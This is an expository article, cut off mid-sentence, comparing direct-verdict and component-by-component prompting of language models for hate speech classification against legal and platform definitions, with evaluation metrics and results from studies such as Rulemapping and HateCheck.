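# Factor-by-factor prompting versus a single verdict in hate speech classification

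## Multi-part definitions of hate speech and the ways to ask a model about them

Hate speech is, roughly, abuse or hostility directed at people because of their religion, ethnicity or other group membership. Many states punish some of it and the large online platforms remove much more, but they don't agree on what it is. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, gathered 493 definitions from laws, platform rules, dictionaries, research papers and Wikipedia, and broke them into parts under the headings of target, intent and act. Some definitions are very general, while others list protected characteristics, purposes and kinds of conduct at length.

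A moderator can give a large language model a multi-part definition of hate speech and ask whether a post falls under it. A *direct verdict*, also called a holistic verdict, is a single answer to the question "is this hate speech?", given without first assessing each part of the definition. In *factor-by-factor prompting*, the model assesses each part before any overall verdict is given. Researchers disagree about which method is more accurate, which is more consistent when the same text is judged again, and which is more faithful, meaning that the model's stated reasons are what produced its verdict.

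### Two legal definitions, taken apart

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty, obliges states to prohibit by law "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". This definition has at least four parts, or *components*. Someone must advocate something; the thing advocated must be hatred; the hatred must be based on nationality, race or religion; and the advocacy must amount to incitement to one of the three listed outcomes.

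The terms in Article 20(2) also need defining. According to the *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a short guide to the article, advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred publicly, and incitement requires an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against members of the group. The article's text doesn't mention intention, which comes in only through the definition of "advocacy", so a model prompted with that text alone may not apply the requirement.

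The EU's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) set a common minimum for member states' criminal law. Article 1(1)(a) requires them to punish "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. The article covers only intentional conduct.

| Component | Article 20(2) of the Covenant | Article 1(1)(a) of the Framework Decision |
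|---|---|---|
| Whose group | National, racial or religious | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin |
| Conduct | Advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement | Inciting |
| Incitement to what | Discrimination, hostility or violence | Violence or hatred |
| Intention | Implied by "advocacy" | Express |
| Publicity | Implied by "advocacy" | Express |

Incitement to discrimination is enough under the Covenant, while the EU Framework Decision names only violence and hatred. Article 1(2) of the Framework Decision also lets a member state choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. A post can therefore meet Article 1(1)(a) and still be lawful in a country that has made that choice.

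Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, turned Article 1(1)(a) into a series of yes/no decisions for people labelling social media posts, with two main questions: does the post address a protected group, and does it incite hatred or violence against that group? They left out publicity, which a public post always satisfies, and the optional conditions, which only a few member states apply. On their reading, "refugees" or "foreigners" alone is too general to count as a protected group, although section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which puts the EU decision into German law, covers a wider range of groups. Splitting a definition makes its vague terms easier to find but does not settle what they mean. Zufall and colleagues found no detailed definition of "inciting hatred" in the EU text, for example, and borrowed one from German case law.

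Platform policies have a similar structure. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of Meta, YouTube, X, Reddit and TikTok with definitions from the United Nations, the Council of Europe and others, and finds that all of them combine a protected target with hostile content. They vary in what hostile content they include. The quoted policies of Meta and TikTok cover claims or stereotypes that demean a group, while the entry for X includes dehumanising language but does not mention exclusion or violence.

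The target is the component that separates hate speech from other abuse. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "They should lock you up!", a threatening message that is not hate speech even when the person it addresses belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for that group at the end makes it hate speech, because the slur ties the threat to the person's membership in the group.

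### Elements and factors

An *element* is a component that must be met for the definition to apply. A *factor* is a component that a judge weighs with others, and it need not decide the matter alone.

The elements of the offence in Article 1(1)(a) combine as intention AND publicity AND a covered group AND (violence OR hatred). A post that incites hatred against a group not on the list is therefore outside the article, however vicious it is. A slur is usually a factor rather than an element. It makes hate speech more likely, but many hateful posts contain no slur, and a person who quotes one to condemn it has not written hate speech. The speaker's standing and the reach of the speech, which the UN's Rabat threshold test considers, also come in degrees.

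The role a component plays depends on the definition. Khurana and colleagues propose five criteria for writing a definition: the target groups, their dominance in society, the characteristics of the speaker, the type of negative reference, and the likely consequences. For dominance, a definition can exclude abuse of dominant groups, treat it like any other abuse, or count it only under stricter conditions, such as when it calls for violence. Non-dominant status is a required element under the first option but only lowers the threshold under the third.

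The distinction matters for prompting because one wrong answer about an element can change the verdict. Suppose a definition has three elements, and a model answers the question about each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. On a post that meets all three elements, the model answers "yes" to all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so a strict rule that requires all three misses the other 27%. The same rule reduces false alarms, since one correct "no" is enough to clear a post. Real errors are seldom independent, so the 73% figure illustrates only the direction of a strict rule's effect.

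### Four ways of asking

HateCheck, a test set by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), defines hate speech as abuse directed at a protected group, or at an individual because he or she belongs to one. An invented post such as "Estate agents are greedy little liars, every last one of them" is mildly abusive, but it is not hate speech under this definition because it targets an occupation, which is not among the protected characteristics.

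The simplest approach is the direct verdict, in which the prompt asks for a final label but never for a ruling on a component of the definition. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared models on four hate speech datasets and published the prompts. The barest one reads "Classify the text for hate speech" and lists two permitted outputs, non-hate and hate. A fuller version begins with the dataset's definition and explains each label. The direct prompt used for the comparison with component questions also contained the rule for combining components and the whole list of component questions, but the model returned only a verdict. These prompts are so different that a result for the last does not carry over to the first.

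Another approach is to ask the model about the components and apply a fixed rule to reach the verdict. The model's ruling on one component is a *component answer*, and the rule that turns these answers into a verdict is a *combination rule*. For HateCheck, Paschalides and colleagues asked whether the text targets a protected group, or a person because of membership in it, and whether the text conveys abuse toward that target. Their rule classifies the text as hate if both answers are yes for the same target, and as non-hate otherwise. They asked the models they ran themselves each question separately. The two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, gave all their component answers in one response and were instructed not to return a verdict. A combination rule can also allow more than one way to reach a verdict of hate. For Dynamic, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool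 classifiers, the rule required intent and either support for a hateful entity or hostile conduct toward a covered group.

The rule for combining answers can also be learned from labelled data instead of fixed in advance. Girón and colleagues ask a model ten yes/no questions covering, among other things, the protected target, slurs, dehumanisation, threats, whether the speaker endorses the message, and whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked. They ask each question in a separate call so that one answer cannot influence another, and the model writes a short justification before answering yes or no. The answers form a row of ten ones and zeros, with 1,024 possible combinations. A decision tree, which is a small flowchart of yes/no splits fitted to labelled examples, then maps the row to a verdict. Girón and colleagues decided against a fixed rule because what counts as hate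 speech differs between datasets, so a rule that suits one may work poorly on another. They also stress that no prompt mentions the final label, which is true of the questions, but the system message opens by addressing the model as an expert in hate speech detection and so reveals the purpose.

The remaining approach asks the model for a ruling on each component and then a conclusion, all in one response. The model combines the rulings itself. It generates each ruling from text that includes the earlier ones, but nothing outside the model ensures that the conclusion follows from them. A model can write that the target is unprotected and still conclude that the post is hate speech.

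For the estate agents, a model that reads the post correctly would return something like this:

| Way of asking | What the model returns | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, no definition | "Hate" or "non-hate"; either is conceivable | The notion of hate speech the model acquired in training |
| Direct verdict, definition in the prompt | "Non-hate" | The model's application of the definition |
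| Component questions, fixed rule | Targeting: no. Abuse: yes. | The rule requires two yes answers, so non-hate |
| Component questions, learned rule | Ten answers, with "no" for protected target, slur, threat and incitement | The tree: non-hate if its training labels treated a protected target as necessary |
| One response with rulings and conclusion | "Target: estate agents, an occupation, not protected. Conduct: insulting. Conclusion: not hate speech." | The model |

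Of the component methods, only the learned rule might still produce "hate" from correct component answers without anyone misapplying anything. If the people who labelled the training data treated sweeping insults against any group as hateful, the tree would learn that pattern.

Posts that attack groups outside the legal definition are common. In the German data that Zufall and colleagues labelled, one post insults "do-gooders" and another calls for shooting left-wing people. Neither is punishable under the EU minimum standard, because the standard doesn't list either group. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had classed as abuse or insult, under 1% were punishable.

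### Precision, recall, macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa

Researchers score a model by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, which people gave to the same texts. Korre and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this way on 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of them labelled hateful. They gave the model a definition of hate speech from the Macedonian Wikipedia and counted a refusal to answer as "not hate".

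| | Model: hate | Model: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: hate | 183 | 67 | 250 |
| Label: not hate | 36 | 214 | 250 |
| Total | 219 | 281 | 500 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, here 183 out of 219, or 0.84. *Recall* is the share of hateful texts that the model flags, here 183 out of 250, or 0.73. Raising one tends to lower the other, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the definition and asked for a direct verdict on posts from HateXplain, a collection drawn from Twitter and Gab. The model flagged 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were labeled hateful.

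F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. It is 0.78 for the hate class in the table and 0.81 for the "not hate" class. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two, 0.79.

The averaging matters when one class is much larger than the other. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, 24% of the test comments are hateful. A program that called every comment "not hate" would be right 76% of the time but catch no hate speech, and its macro-F1 would be 0.43.

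*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two judges after allowing for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. In the table, the model's verdicts match the labels on 397 of 500 posts, a rate of 0.794. A judge who flagged 219 posts at random would match the labels half the time, so kappa is (0.794 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.59. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The two judges can also be two people or two runs of one model. When three trained annotators marked which components each of the 493 definitions contained, a task that only involved spotting words in the text, their average kappa was 0.64.

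### HateCheck as a test set

A classifier can score well overall and still have a particular weakness, such as flagging any sentence that contains a slur. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck to expose such weaknesses. It has 29 functional tests, each for one ability, which they chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing civil society groups. The version in common use has 3,728 short constructed sentences, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 not, and covers seven target groups.

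Much of HateCheck's value comes from contrasting hateful cases with similar non-hateful ones. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the design to ten languages, describes the non-hateful cases as sharing vocabulary with hate while being unambiguously harmless. One example is counter-speech, which quotes or refers to a hateful remark in order to oppose it. These cases are especially useful for multi-part definitions because a sentence often fails to meet exactly one component. For example, abuse aimed at an occupation doesn't target a protected group, and negated hate names a protected group without abusing it.

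Hateful sentences make up 69% of HateCheck, a far higher share than in ordinary platform traffic, so a model's precision on HateCheck does not indicate its precision on a platform. A program that labeled every sentence hateful would score an F1 of 0.81 on the hate class, but a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The sentences have also been public for years, so they may have been in a model's training data. Paschalides and colleagues could not rule this out for any of their datasets.

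### Matching the label, following the definition, repeating the answer

Most studies report how often the model's verdict matches the reference label. This figure doesn't measure whether the model followed the definition in the prompt, though readers tend to interpret it that way. Suppose a dataset's annotators marked the post about estate agents as hate. A model that applied the HateCheck definition faithfully would return "non-hate" and be marked wrong.

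Labels depart from definitions for several reasons. Some projects deliberately collect annotators' own views, which researchers call a descriptive approach, while others take a prescriptive approach and require annotators to follow written criteria. Khurana and colleagues argue that most hate speech datasets should be prescriptive because they are used as training data, but that many have definitions loose enough to allow personal judgement. Sometimes no definition is available. The annotation instructions for HateXplain are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues substituted the definition from an earlier dataset with the same three classes. A low score on HateXplain may therefore mean only that the substitute differs from the instructions the annotators followed.

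Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, in *DefVerify* (2024), examined six widely used hate speech datasets. For most of them, models trained on the data failed to recognise aspects of hate speech that were explicit in the dataset's own definition. The labels or the training may be at fault, but in either case, training on the labels was not enough for the models to learn the full definition.

Prompting allows a more direct test, since an experimenter can change the definition and hold the text fixed. When Paschalides and colleagues added a dataset's definition and label descriptions to the bare prompt, up to 28% of a model's verdicts changed. Agreement with the labels rose significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons, fell significantly in 8, and did not change significantly in 12. The added text therefore affected the verdicts, but the labels cannot show whether the models were applying the definition.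 Paschalides and colleagues point out that testing this would require the same texts labelled under several definitions, with a human label for each component. Korre and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their 500 posts, that models rely more on their training than on the definition supplied. Their evidence is a reading of one small model's errors, including its classification of a sentence about being "infected with communism" as not hateful under a definition that covers political views. The conclusion is plausible for models of that date but untested for current ones.

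An utterance has no single correct label independent of the definition used. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, observe that the same utterance can be legally protected, removable under a platform's policy, and toxic in one dataset but not in another, without anyone being inconsistent. They would rather judge moderation by whether it reduces harm than by how well it matches labels. That is a reasonable aim for a platform, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a post meets Article 1(1)(a).

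*Rerun consistency* is a separate measure of how often a model gives the same answer when the same text and prompt are submitted again. Measuring it requires repeated runs but no labels. Korre and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, to zero to exclude variation. That was sensible for comparing definitions, but it means their scores don't show how much the answers would vary at ordinary settings. A model that called the post about estate agents hate speech in all of a hundred runs would have perfect rerun consistency but would be wrong every time under the HateCheck definition.

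## The case for separate answers joined by a fixed legal rule

Researchers who work on German criminal law have made the fullest case for asking about each component separately and combining the answers by a fixed rule. They start from the procedure of a court, which rules on each element of an offence and convicts only if the combination that the statute requires is present. They argue that a model that gives a direct verdict skips this procedure and ends up judging whether a post is offensive, which is easier than judging whether it is illegal. It then flags far too many posts, because most offensive posts are lawful. They would have the model answer one narrow question per element and apply a rule that a lawyer has written beforehand to reach the verdict.

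In Germany, "hate speech" is not itself an offence. In their University of Freiburg lecture notes, *Hate speech im Internet*, Janssen and Hefendehl explain that lawyers instead check a statement against particular sections of the Criminal Code, mainly section 130 on incitement to hatred and sections 185 onwards on insult and defamation.

They use a form of argument called the *legal syllogism*. Its major premise is a rule (whoever does A and B commits the offence), its minor premise is a finding about the case (this person did A and B), and the verdict follows. German lawyers call the matching of facts to elements *Subsumtion*. Common-law students learn a similar routine called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) also uses the syllogism as a design for software, in which people write the rule, a language model makes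 the findings, and a program draws the conclusion.

### Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code

Section 130(1) carries a sentence of three months to five years in prison and has two alternatives. No. 1 covers inciting hatred, or calling for violent or arbitrary measures, against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual because he or she belongs to one. No. 2 covers violating the human dignity of others by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming such a group or individual. In both cases the act must also be "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". Seven subsections follow, and subsection 3 bans Holocaust denial.

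Courts have had to decide what even these precise-looking words cover. The original section of 1871 dealt with incitement to violence between social "classes", and it was unclear whether these included religious groups, according to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026). The Imperial Court did not hold until 1899 that Jews were a "class" under the provision.

### A decision tree for people without legal training

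Zufall and colleagues wanted to know whether laypeople could reach a lawyer's verdict by answering simple questions. Their decision tree for the EU Framework Decision has three steps:

1. Does the post address a group of persons, or a person as a member of a group? If neither, it is not punishable.
2. Does one of the characteristics on the Framework Decision's list define the group? If none does, the post is not punishable.
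3. With respect to that group, does the post incite hatred or incite violence? Either one makes it punishable.

Before building this version, they ran a trial on section 130 itself, using 156 German posts invented by volunteers. They avoided real posts because prosecutors would have had to investigate every punishable one. Public prosecutors from a cybercrime centre judged the posts using their legal training, without a decision tree. One group of lay annotators read the text of section 130 and gave a direct verdict, while another answered the component questions, and a rule derived the verdict from their answers.

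A follow-up study, *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025), reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for agreement among prosecutors. Agreement with the prosecutors was 0.48 for lay annotators who answered the component questions and 0.31 for those who worked from the statute alone. This is good evidence for the position, although only two people used the question scheme and three worked without it. The scheme also included definitions of the legal terms, which the other group lacked, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the question. The prosecutors had the highest agreement without using the scheme, though legal training had presumably taught them to think in terms of legal elements.

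Zufall and colleagues then labelled a larger dataset of about 1,000 posts under the EU standard. Two paid laypeople labelled every post and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. Kappa between pairs of these annotators was 0.52 to 0.70 on whether a post had any target group and on whether it contained any of the listed conduct, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether it was punishable. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the annotators made no separate interpretation. The rule derived the "punishable" label from their component labels, so the disagreement must come from the components. It lowers kappa sharply because punishable posts are rare. For example, two annotators who each mark 40 posts in 1,000 as punishable, and overlap on 20 of them, agree on 96% of the posts but have a kappa of just 0.48.

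After a legal expert settled the annotators' differences, Zufall and colleagues counted only 40 punishable posts out of 1,006, and about half of those came from the made-up posts. They used these labels to train two systems. One was a single classifier that learned to predict directly whether a post was punishable. The other was a set of classifiers, one per component, whose outputs went through the decision tree.

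| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Component classifiers and decision tree | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The 0.03 gain in F1 is too small to rely on with only 40 positive cases. The component system found about 17 of the 40 punishable posts and raised about 25 false alarms, while the direct classifier found about 11 and raised about 5. Splitting the task therefore increased recall but reduced precision.

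Both systems were fine-tuned versions of GBERT, a German language model that has to learn each label from examples. Neither was given a definition in a prompt, so the result doesn't carry over to a modern model that can use one. But the direct classifier does illustrate the problem that separate answers are meant to solve, because it had learned to recognise violent language regardless of the target. It flagged a post that only repeated the word "deport" and named no group, and another that called for violence against gay men, whom the EU list leaves out.

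### Rulemapping

Von Cossel's study, from May 2026, applies the same idea to prompted language models. Von Cossel has an interest in the outcome, since he lists affiliations with both the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg and the Rulemapping Group in Berlin, and the experiments ran on a proprietary commercial version of the Rulemapping method. Rulemapping began as a purely symbolic method, without language models, and German courts, law firms and agencies have used it for more than two decades.

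A Rulemap is a tree of questions. The root is the question of whether the offence is complete, the branches break it into smaller questions, and the leaves are questions with a yes or no answer. Each branching point has a logical operator such as AND or OR, and a program works upwards from the leaves to the root. For section 130(1) no. 1 the tree is:

- Offence = attacking action AND suited to disturb the public peace AND protected target
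- Attacking action = incitement to hatred OR call for violent or arbitrary measures
- Protected target = protected group OR section of the population OR individual attacked for belonging to one

To show how it works, von Cossel takes a post from Zufall and colleagues' dataset. It calls "German potatoes" a degenerate, subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out and replaced. "Potato" is a derogatory slang term for ethnic Germans. The analysis, which is the author's own and not a model's, goes as follows:

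1. *Attacking action.* The post calls for violent measures. One true leaf is enough under OR, so this branch is true.
2. *Protected target.* Section 130 protects majorities as well as minorities. Germans are a national group, and as they make up only about 90% of the country's residents, they are also a section of the population. This branch is true.
3. *Public peace.* Members of the demographic majority do not face the systemic vulnerability and realistic threat of exclusion that this element requires, according to a legal commentary that von Cossel cites. This leaf is false.
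4. *Verdict.* True AND false AND true is false, so the post is not punishable under no. 1.

Someone who disagrees with the verdict knows that the dispute is about the public peace. But the public-peace answer alone decides the case, and it rests on a view of the law that von Cossel calls contested. Zufall and colleagues' tree has no public-peace question and would classify the same post as punishable, because the post incites violence against a group defined by national origin.

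In the version with language models, an expert decides for each leaf whether a program can compute the answer or a model has to judge. A program can compute a limitation period from two dates, for example, but for a social media post the model may have to judge every leaf. The model receives the post, the question and a short note on that element, and must answer yes or no. The expert condenses the note from legal commentaries and court decisions. A legal researcher who did not specialise in section 130 built the tree and notes in about three hours, then spent another four to five hours refining them on some 50 posts outside the test data.

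The test data were 868 posts from Zufall and colleagues' dataset, those on which the two lay annotators agreed. Six language models judged each post under three conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it:

- *Rulemapping*: leaf questions with their notes, and a fixed combination rule.
- *Long-context*: one prompt with the full statute, a definition of each element and a description in words of how the elements combine. The model worked through the elements in the style of a German legal opinion and then gave a verdict.
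- *Zero-context*: a prompt that named section 130(1) and asked for "y" or "n", with no statute text and no definitions.

Only the zero-context condition is a direct verdict. In the long-context condition the model rules on each element and combines the rulings itself. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Model | Rulemapping | Long-context | Zero-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
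| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

The study's headline result is precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and recall of 0.82 to 0.89, against precision of 0.34 to 0.49 for "unconstrained prompting". Those figures describe the three best models, and the baseline range mixes the long-context and zero-context conditions. Precision rose for all six models, and the improvement was very large for Mistral Large, GPT-4o and o1. DeepSeek V3 still flagged too many posts, while OSS 120B missed half of the punishable ones. GPT-5 mini missed 86% of them, so its F1 score fell from 0.49 with the zero-context prompt to 0.23 with the Rulemap. Its accuracy was still 0.92, about the same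 as labeling every post lawful would achieve. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently under either kind of prompt.

The reference labels also favour the method somewhat, because they were produced in the same way. Laypeople answered questions about 15 components, and a rule turned their answers into a verdict. It is unclear exactly which rule was used. Von Cossel describes it as Zufall and colleagues' decision tree, but the published scores imply about 80 punishable posts among the 868, twice as many as Zufall and colleagues counted in the whole dataset.

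Leaving out the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed also made the test easier. On a separate set of 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, the precision of the three best models under Rulemapping fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. That was still about twice their precision in the other two conditions. But the set has only nine punishable posts, so missing one lowers recall by 11 points, and GPT-5 mini missed all nine.

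Von Cossel proposes using the methods in sequence. A direct prompt costs little to run and misses few punishable posts, so it can screen a large volume of content. The flagged posts can then go through the Rulemap before human review. This seems sensible given the numbers in the table. It would suit the dispute-settlement bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act, which must assess many posts quickly against legal standards.

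### Scope drift

Von Cossel calls the failure of the two baselines *scope drift*, in which a model conflates moral offensiveness with illegality. The suggested cause is the training data, since general hate speech collections train models to recognise toxicity, which is much more common than crime. In DeTox, a collection of about 10,000 German tweets, toxicity labels outnumber illegality labels by roughly nine to one.

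The main example is Holocaust denial, which is banned under subsection 3, while the task covered only subsection 1. Most of the baselines flagged denial posts anyway, and sometimes flagged a post that merely mentioned the Holocaust. Von Cossel gives no count of these errors, and some of the flags may have been correct. JUSTICE notes that conspiracy narratives about Jews often appear together with denial, and such narratives can fall under subsection 1 when they implicitly incite violence.

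Ludwig and colleagues tested this more systematically by asking language models whether the made-up posts were criminally relevant under the wrong section of the code. Some of the sections were irrelevant, and others, such as "section 1000", do not exist. The correct answer was always "no", and a model that always gave it would agree with the experts' verdicts on section 130 only at chance level, a kappa of about 0. Command R+, from Cohere, scored between 0.40 and 0.52 with the wrong sections and 0.32 with the right one. Qwen 2, from Alibaba, scored about the same either way. Both models were evidently responding to how hateful the post was rather than to the law named in the prompt.

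This supports the diagnosis better than anything in the Rulemapping study, but it doesn't show that component questions are the only fix. When Ludwig and colleagues included the text of the irrelevant section in the prompt, Command R+'s score dropped to between 0.03 and 0.07, as it should have, even though the model was still answering a single question. Its score with the text of section 130 stayed at 0.32. Qwen 2 improved much less and continued to score between 0.16 and 0.34 with irrelevant sections.

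### Splitting the question or adding legal material

The leaves of a Rulemap include selected legal commentary, which alone might explain its advantage over the zero-context prompt. The long-context condition tests this. Von Cossel describes that prompt as having the same reasoning steps and statutory context as the Rulemap, yet its precision was only 0.29 to 0.49, so putting the law in the prompt was not enough for high precision in this experiment. For GPT-4o, precision was slightly lower with all the legal material than with none.

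The two conditions still differ in several ways. The Rulemap presents each question separately, shows the model only the note for that element, requires a yes or no, and applies the rule outside the model. The long-context prompt did none of this, so a model could find that an element was missing and still call the post punishable. Applying the fixed rule to the findings the model wrote in the long-context condition would be one way to separate these effects. If precision rose to 0.80, the rule would explain the gain and separate questions would be unnecessary. Von Cossel reports no such comparison. The paper also does not describe any tuning of the baseline prompts to match the hours that went into refining the tree.

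Ludwig and colleagues' study points the other way on the value of splitting. They tested four open models of 2024 on the 150 made-up posts that are public. In the "stages" condition, the model answered a chain of questions about target groups and conduct, and a fixed rule counted the post as punishable if any of the conduct was aimed at a protected group. They then added definitions from case law to the stages. The scores are kappas against the experts' verdicts:

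| Prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, section number only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Direct verdict, statute text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Stages, fixed rule | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Stages, fixed rule, definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Splitting the decision into stages without definitions never beat asking for a direct verdict from the statute text. Stages with definitions beat the direct verdict for three of the four models, so the improvement here came from the added definitions. Giving only the section number scored highest for three models, but the wrong-section test makes it hard to attribute that result to knowledge of section 130. All the scores were far below the experts' 0.79.

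The two studies differ in too many ways to say why they disagree. Von Cossel used stronger models, notes refined on sample posts, and a question about public peace. Ludwig and colleagues fed each answer into the next prompt, so an early mistake could affect later answers. They also averaged over six wordings of each prompt, so their scores depend less on one wording happening to work well.

A study of insult and defamation comes closer to isolating the effect of separate questions. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, worked with 3,263 German tweets and six yes/no decisions for sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. They compared a single prompt containing all six decisions with six separate calls whose answers determined the label. Averaged over four open models, macro-F1 was 0.56 with the single prompt and 0.59 with separate calls, while a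 prompt that gave only the section numbers and titles scored 0.53. The three weaker models did best with separate calls, but the strongest, Gemma-4 26B, scored 0.72 with the single prompt and 0.69 with separate calls.

Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of asking separate questions, since most prompts included worked examples and the separate calls had examples for each decision. It also concerns a different offence. But it suggests that the benefit is modest, depends on the model, and is much smaller than the doubling of precision in von Cossel's best cases.

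### Open-textured elements

A common objection is that splitting an offence into elements doesn't remove the main difficulty. Many legal terms, such as "incites hatred" and "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace", are *open-textured*, meaning that no definition settles in advance every case they cover. A tree can specify exactly how the elements combine, but someone or something still has to decide whether a given post incites hatred, which was the hard part of the original question. Critics made the same complaint about legal expert systems in the 1980s, when researchers translated the British Nationality Act into a computer program.

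Von Cossel accepts much of this. Even the list of protected groups has fluid boundaries, and "section of the population" is vaguer still. A court ruling on the attacking action must weigh the speaker's freedom of expression against public peace and the dignity of the people attacked. The model has to reduce that constitutional judgement to a yes or a no at a single leaf.

Annotators and models also had more trouble with some leaves than others. In Zufall and colleagues' dataset, kappa between the two laypeople was 0.56 for inciting violence and 0.11 for inciting hatred. The study's classifiers had an F1 of 0.72 for violence and 0.11 for hatred, though only 14 posts in the dataset counted as inciting hatred, very few to learn from. The prompted models in Ludwig and colleagues' study needed no training examples but had the same trouble. With definitions in the prompt, Command R+ and Qwen 2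 reached kappas of 0.52 and 0.68 on calls for violence. Neither got above 0.05 on incitement to hatred, whatever definitions or examples the prompt included. A call for violence usually has recognisable wording, while incitement to hatred depends on the effect the writer intended and the effect the words could have.

For some offences, the fixed rule does not decide every case. A disparaging opinion can be a punishable insult under section 185, but it may also be legitimate criticism. The six decisions in the scheme for these offences include whether the statement is an abusive insult, whether it concerns a topic of public interest, and whether it goes beyond plausible criticism mainly to offend. When the answers conflict, a German court balances them in light of the whole case, a step the scheme's designers deliberately left out. Gnadt and colleagues needed a label for every post, so they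 counted the undecided ones as not punishable. These components are in effect factors, which a fixed rule of ANDs and ORs cannot weigh.

Supporters of separate answers defend them partly on grounds of accuracy. A question about one element is narrower than a question about the whole offence, and an expert can give the model just the case law that bears on it. If a question is still too hard, the expert can split it again. For irony and sarcasm, Zufall and colleagues follow the criminal courts in resolving doubts in favour of the accused.

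Separate answers also make the system easier to control. When a court changes the meaning of an element, an expert can rewrite one note and leave the others alone. A reviewer can see which leaf produced a wrong verdict, although the model's answer at a leaf may not reflect how it reached that answer. Von Cossel concedes that the method moves bias into the design of the tree and the choice of notes rather than removing it. A public authority that has to justify its decisions can deal more easily with bias in a document that lawyers can read and dispute than with bias inside a model.

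The argument about control is the more convincing of the two. The accuracy of a leaf still depends on the model that answers it, and six models given the same tree and notes had recall between 0.14 and 0.91. Under the strict AND rule, one wrong "no" also clears a punishable post. Von Cossel defends this strictness as a legal safeguard because it ensures the system never skips a required element, but also suggests using a calibrated probability instead of a yes or no at each leaf, or taking a majority vote across several models.

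## The case for a checklist joined by a learned rule

A fixed rule such as the Rulemap of von Cossel suits a single statute whose structure lawyers have settled. Treaties, platforms and research datasets use many definitions of hate speech, which share most of their components but combine them differently. Some researchers conclude that the same questions can be used for every definition, while the rule for combining the answers is learned from texts labelled under the relevant definition. With a learned rule, nobody has to decide in advance how much weight to give a slur.

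They also expect this method to transfer better between datasets. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the labels of several hate speech datasets. It reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 on test data from the same dataset, but the version trained on Measuring Hate Speech scored only 0.27 on HateCheck. A classifier trained on the full text can learn to rely on words and topics that predict the label in only one dataset. The learned rule receives only yes/no answers, so it has no direct access to the words.

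### Hypothesis engineering

An early version of the checklist used handwritten rules. In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) used BART, a language model trained for *natural language inference*, which means predicting whether a text supports or contradicts a claim about it, called a hypothesis. The model had not been trained on labelled hate speech. They first tested a single claim, "That contains hate speech", which is equivalent to asking for a direct verdict. Accuracy on HateCheck was 79.4% with this wording but only 66.6% with "That is hateful".

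The errors fell into clear groups. The model was right on only 11% of the sentences that abuse an unprotected group, such as a profession, and on none of those that denounce hate speech. Goldzycher and Schneider then wrote four rules, each of which uses further claims to correct the first verdict:

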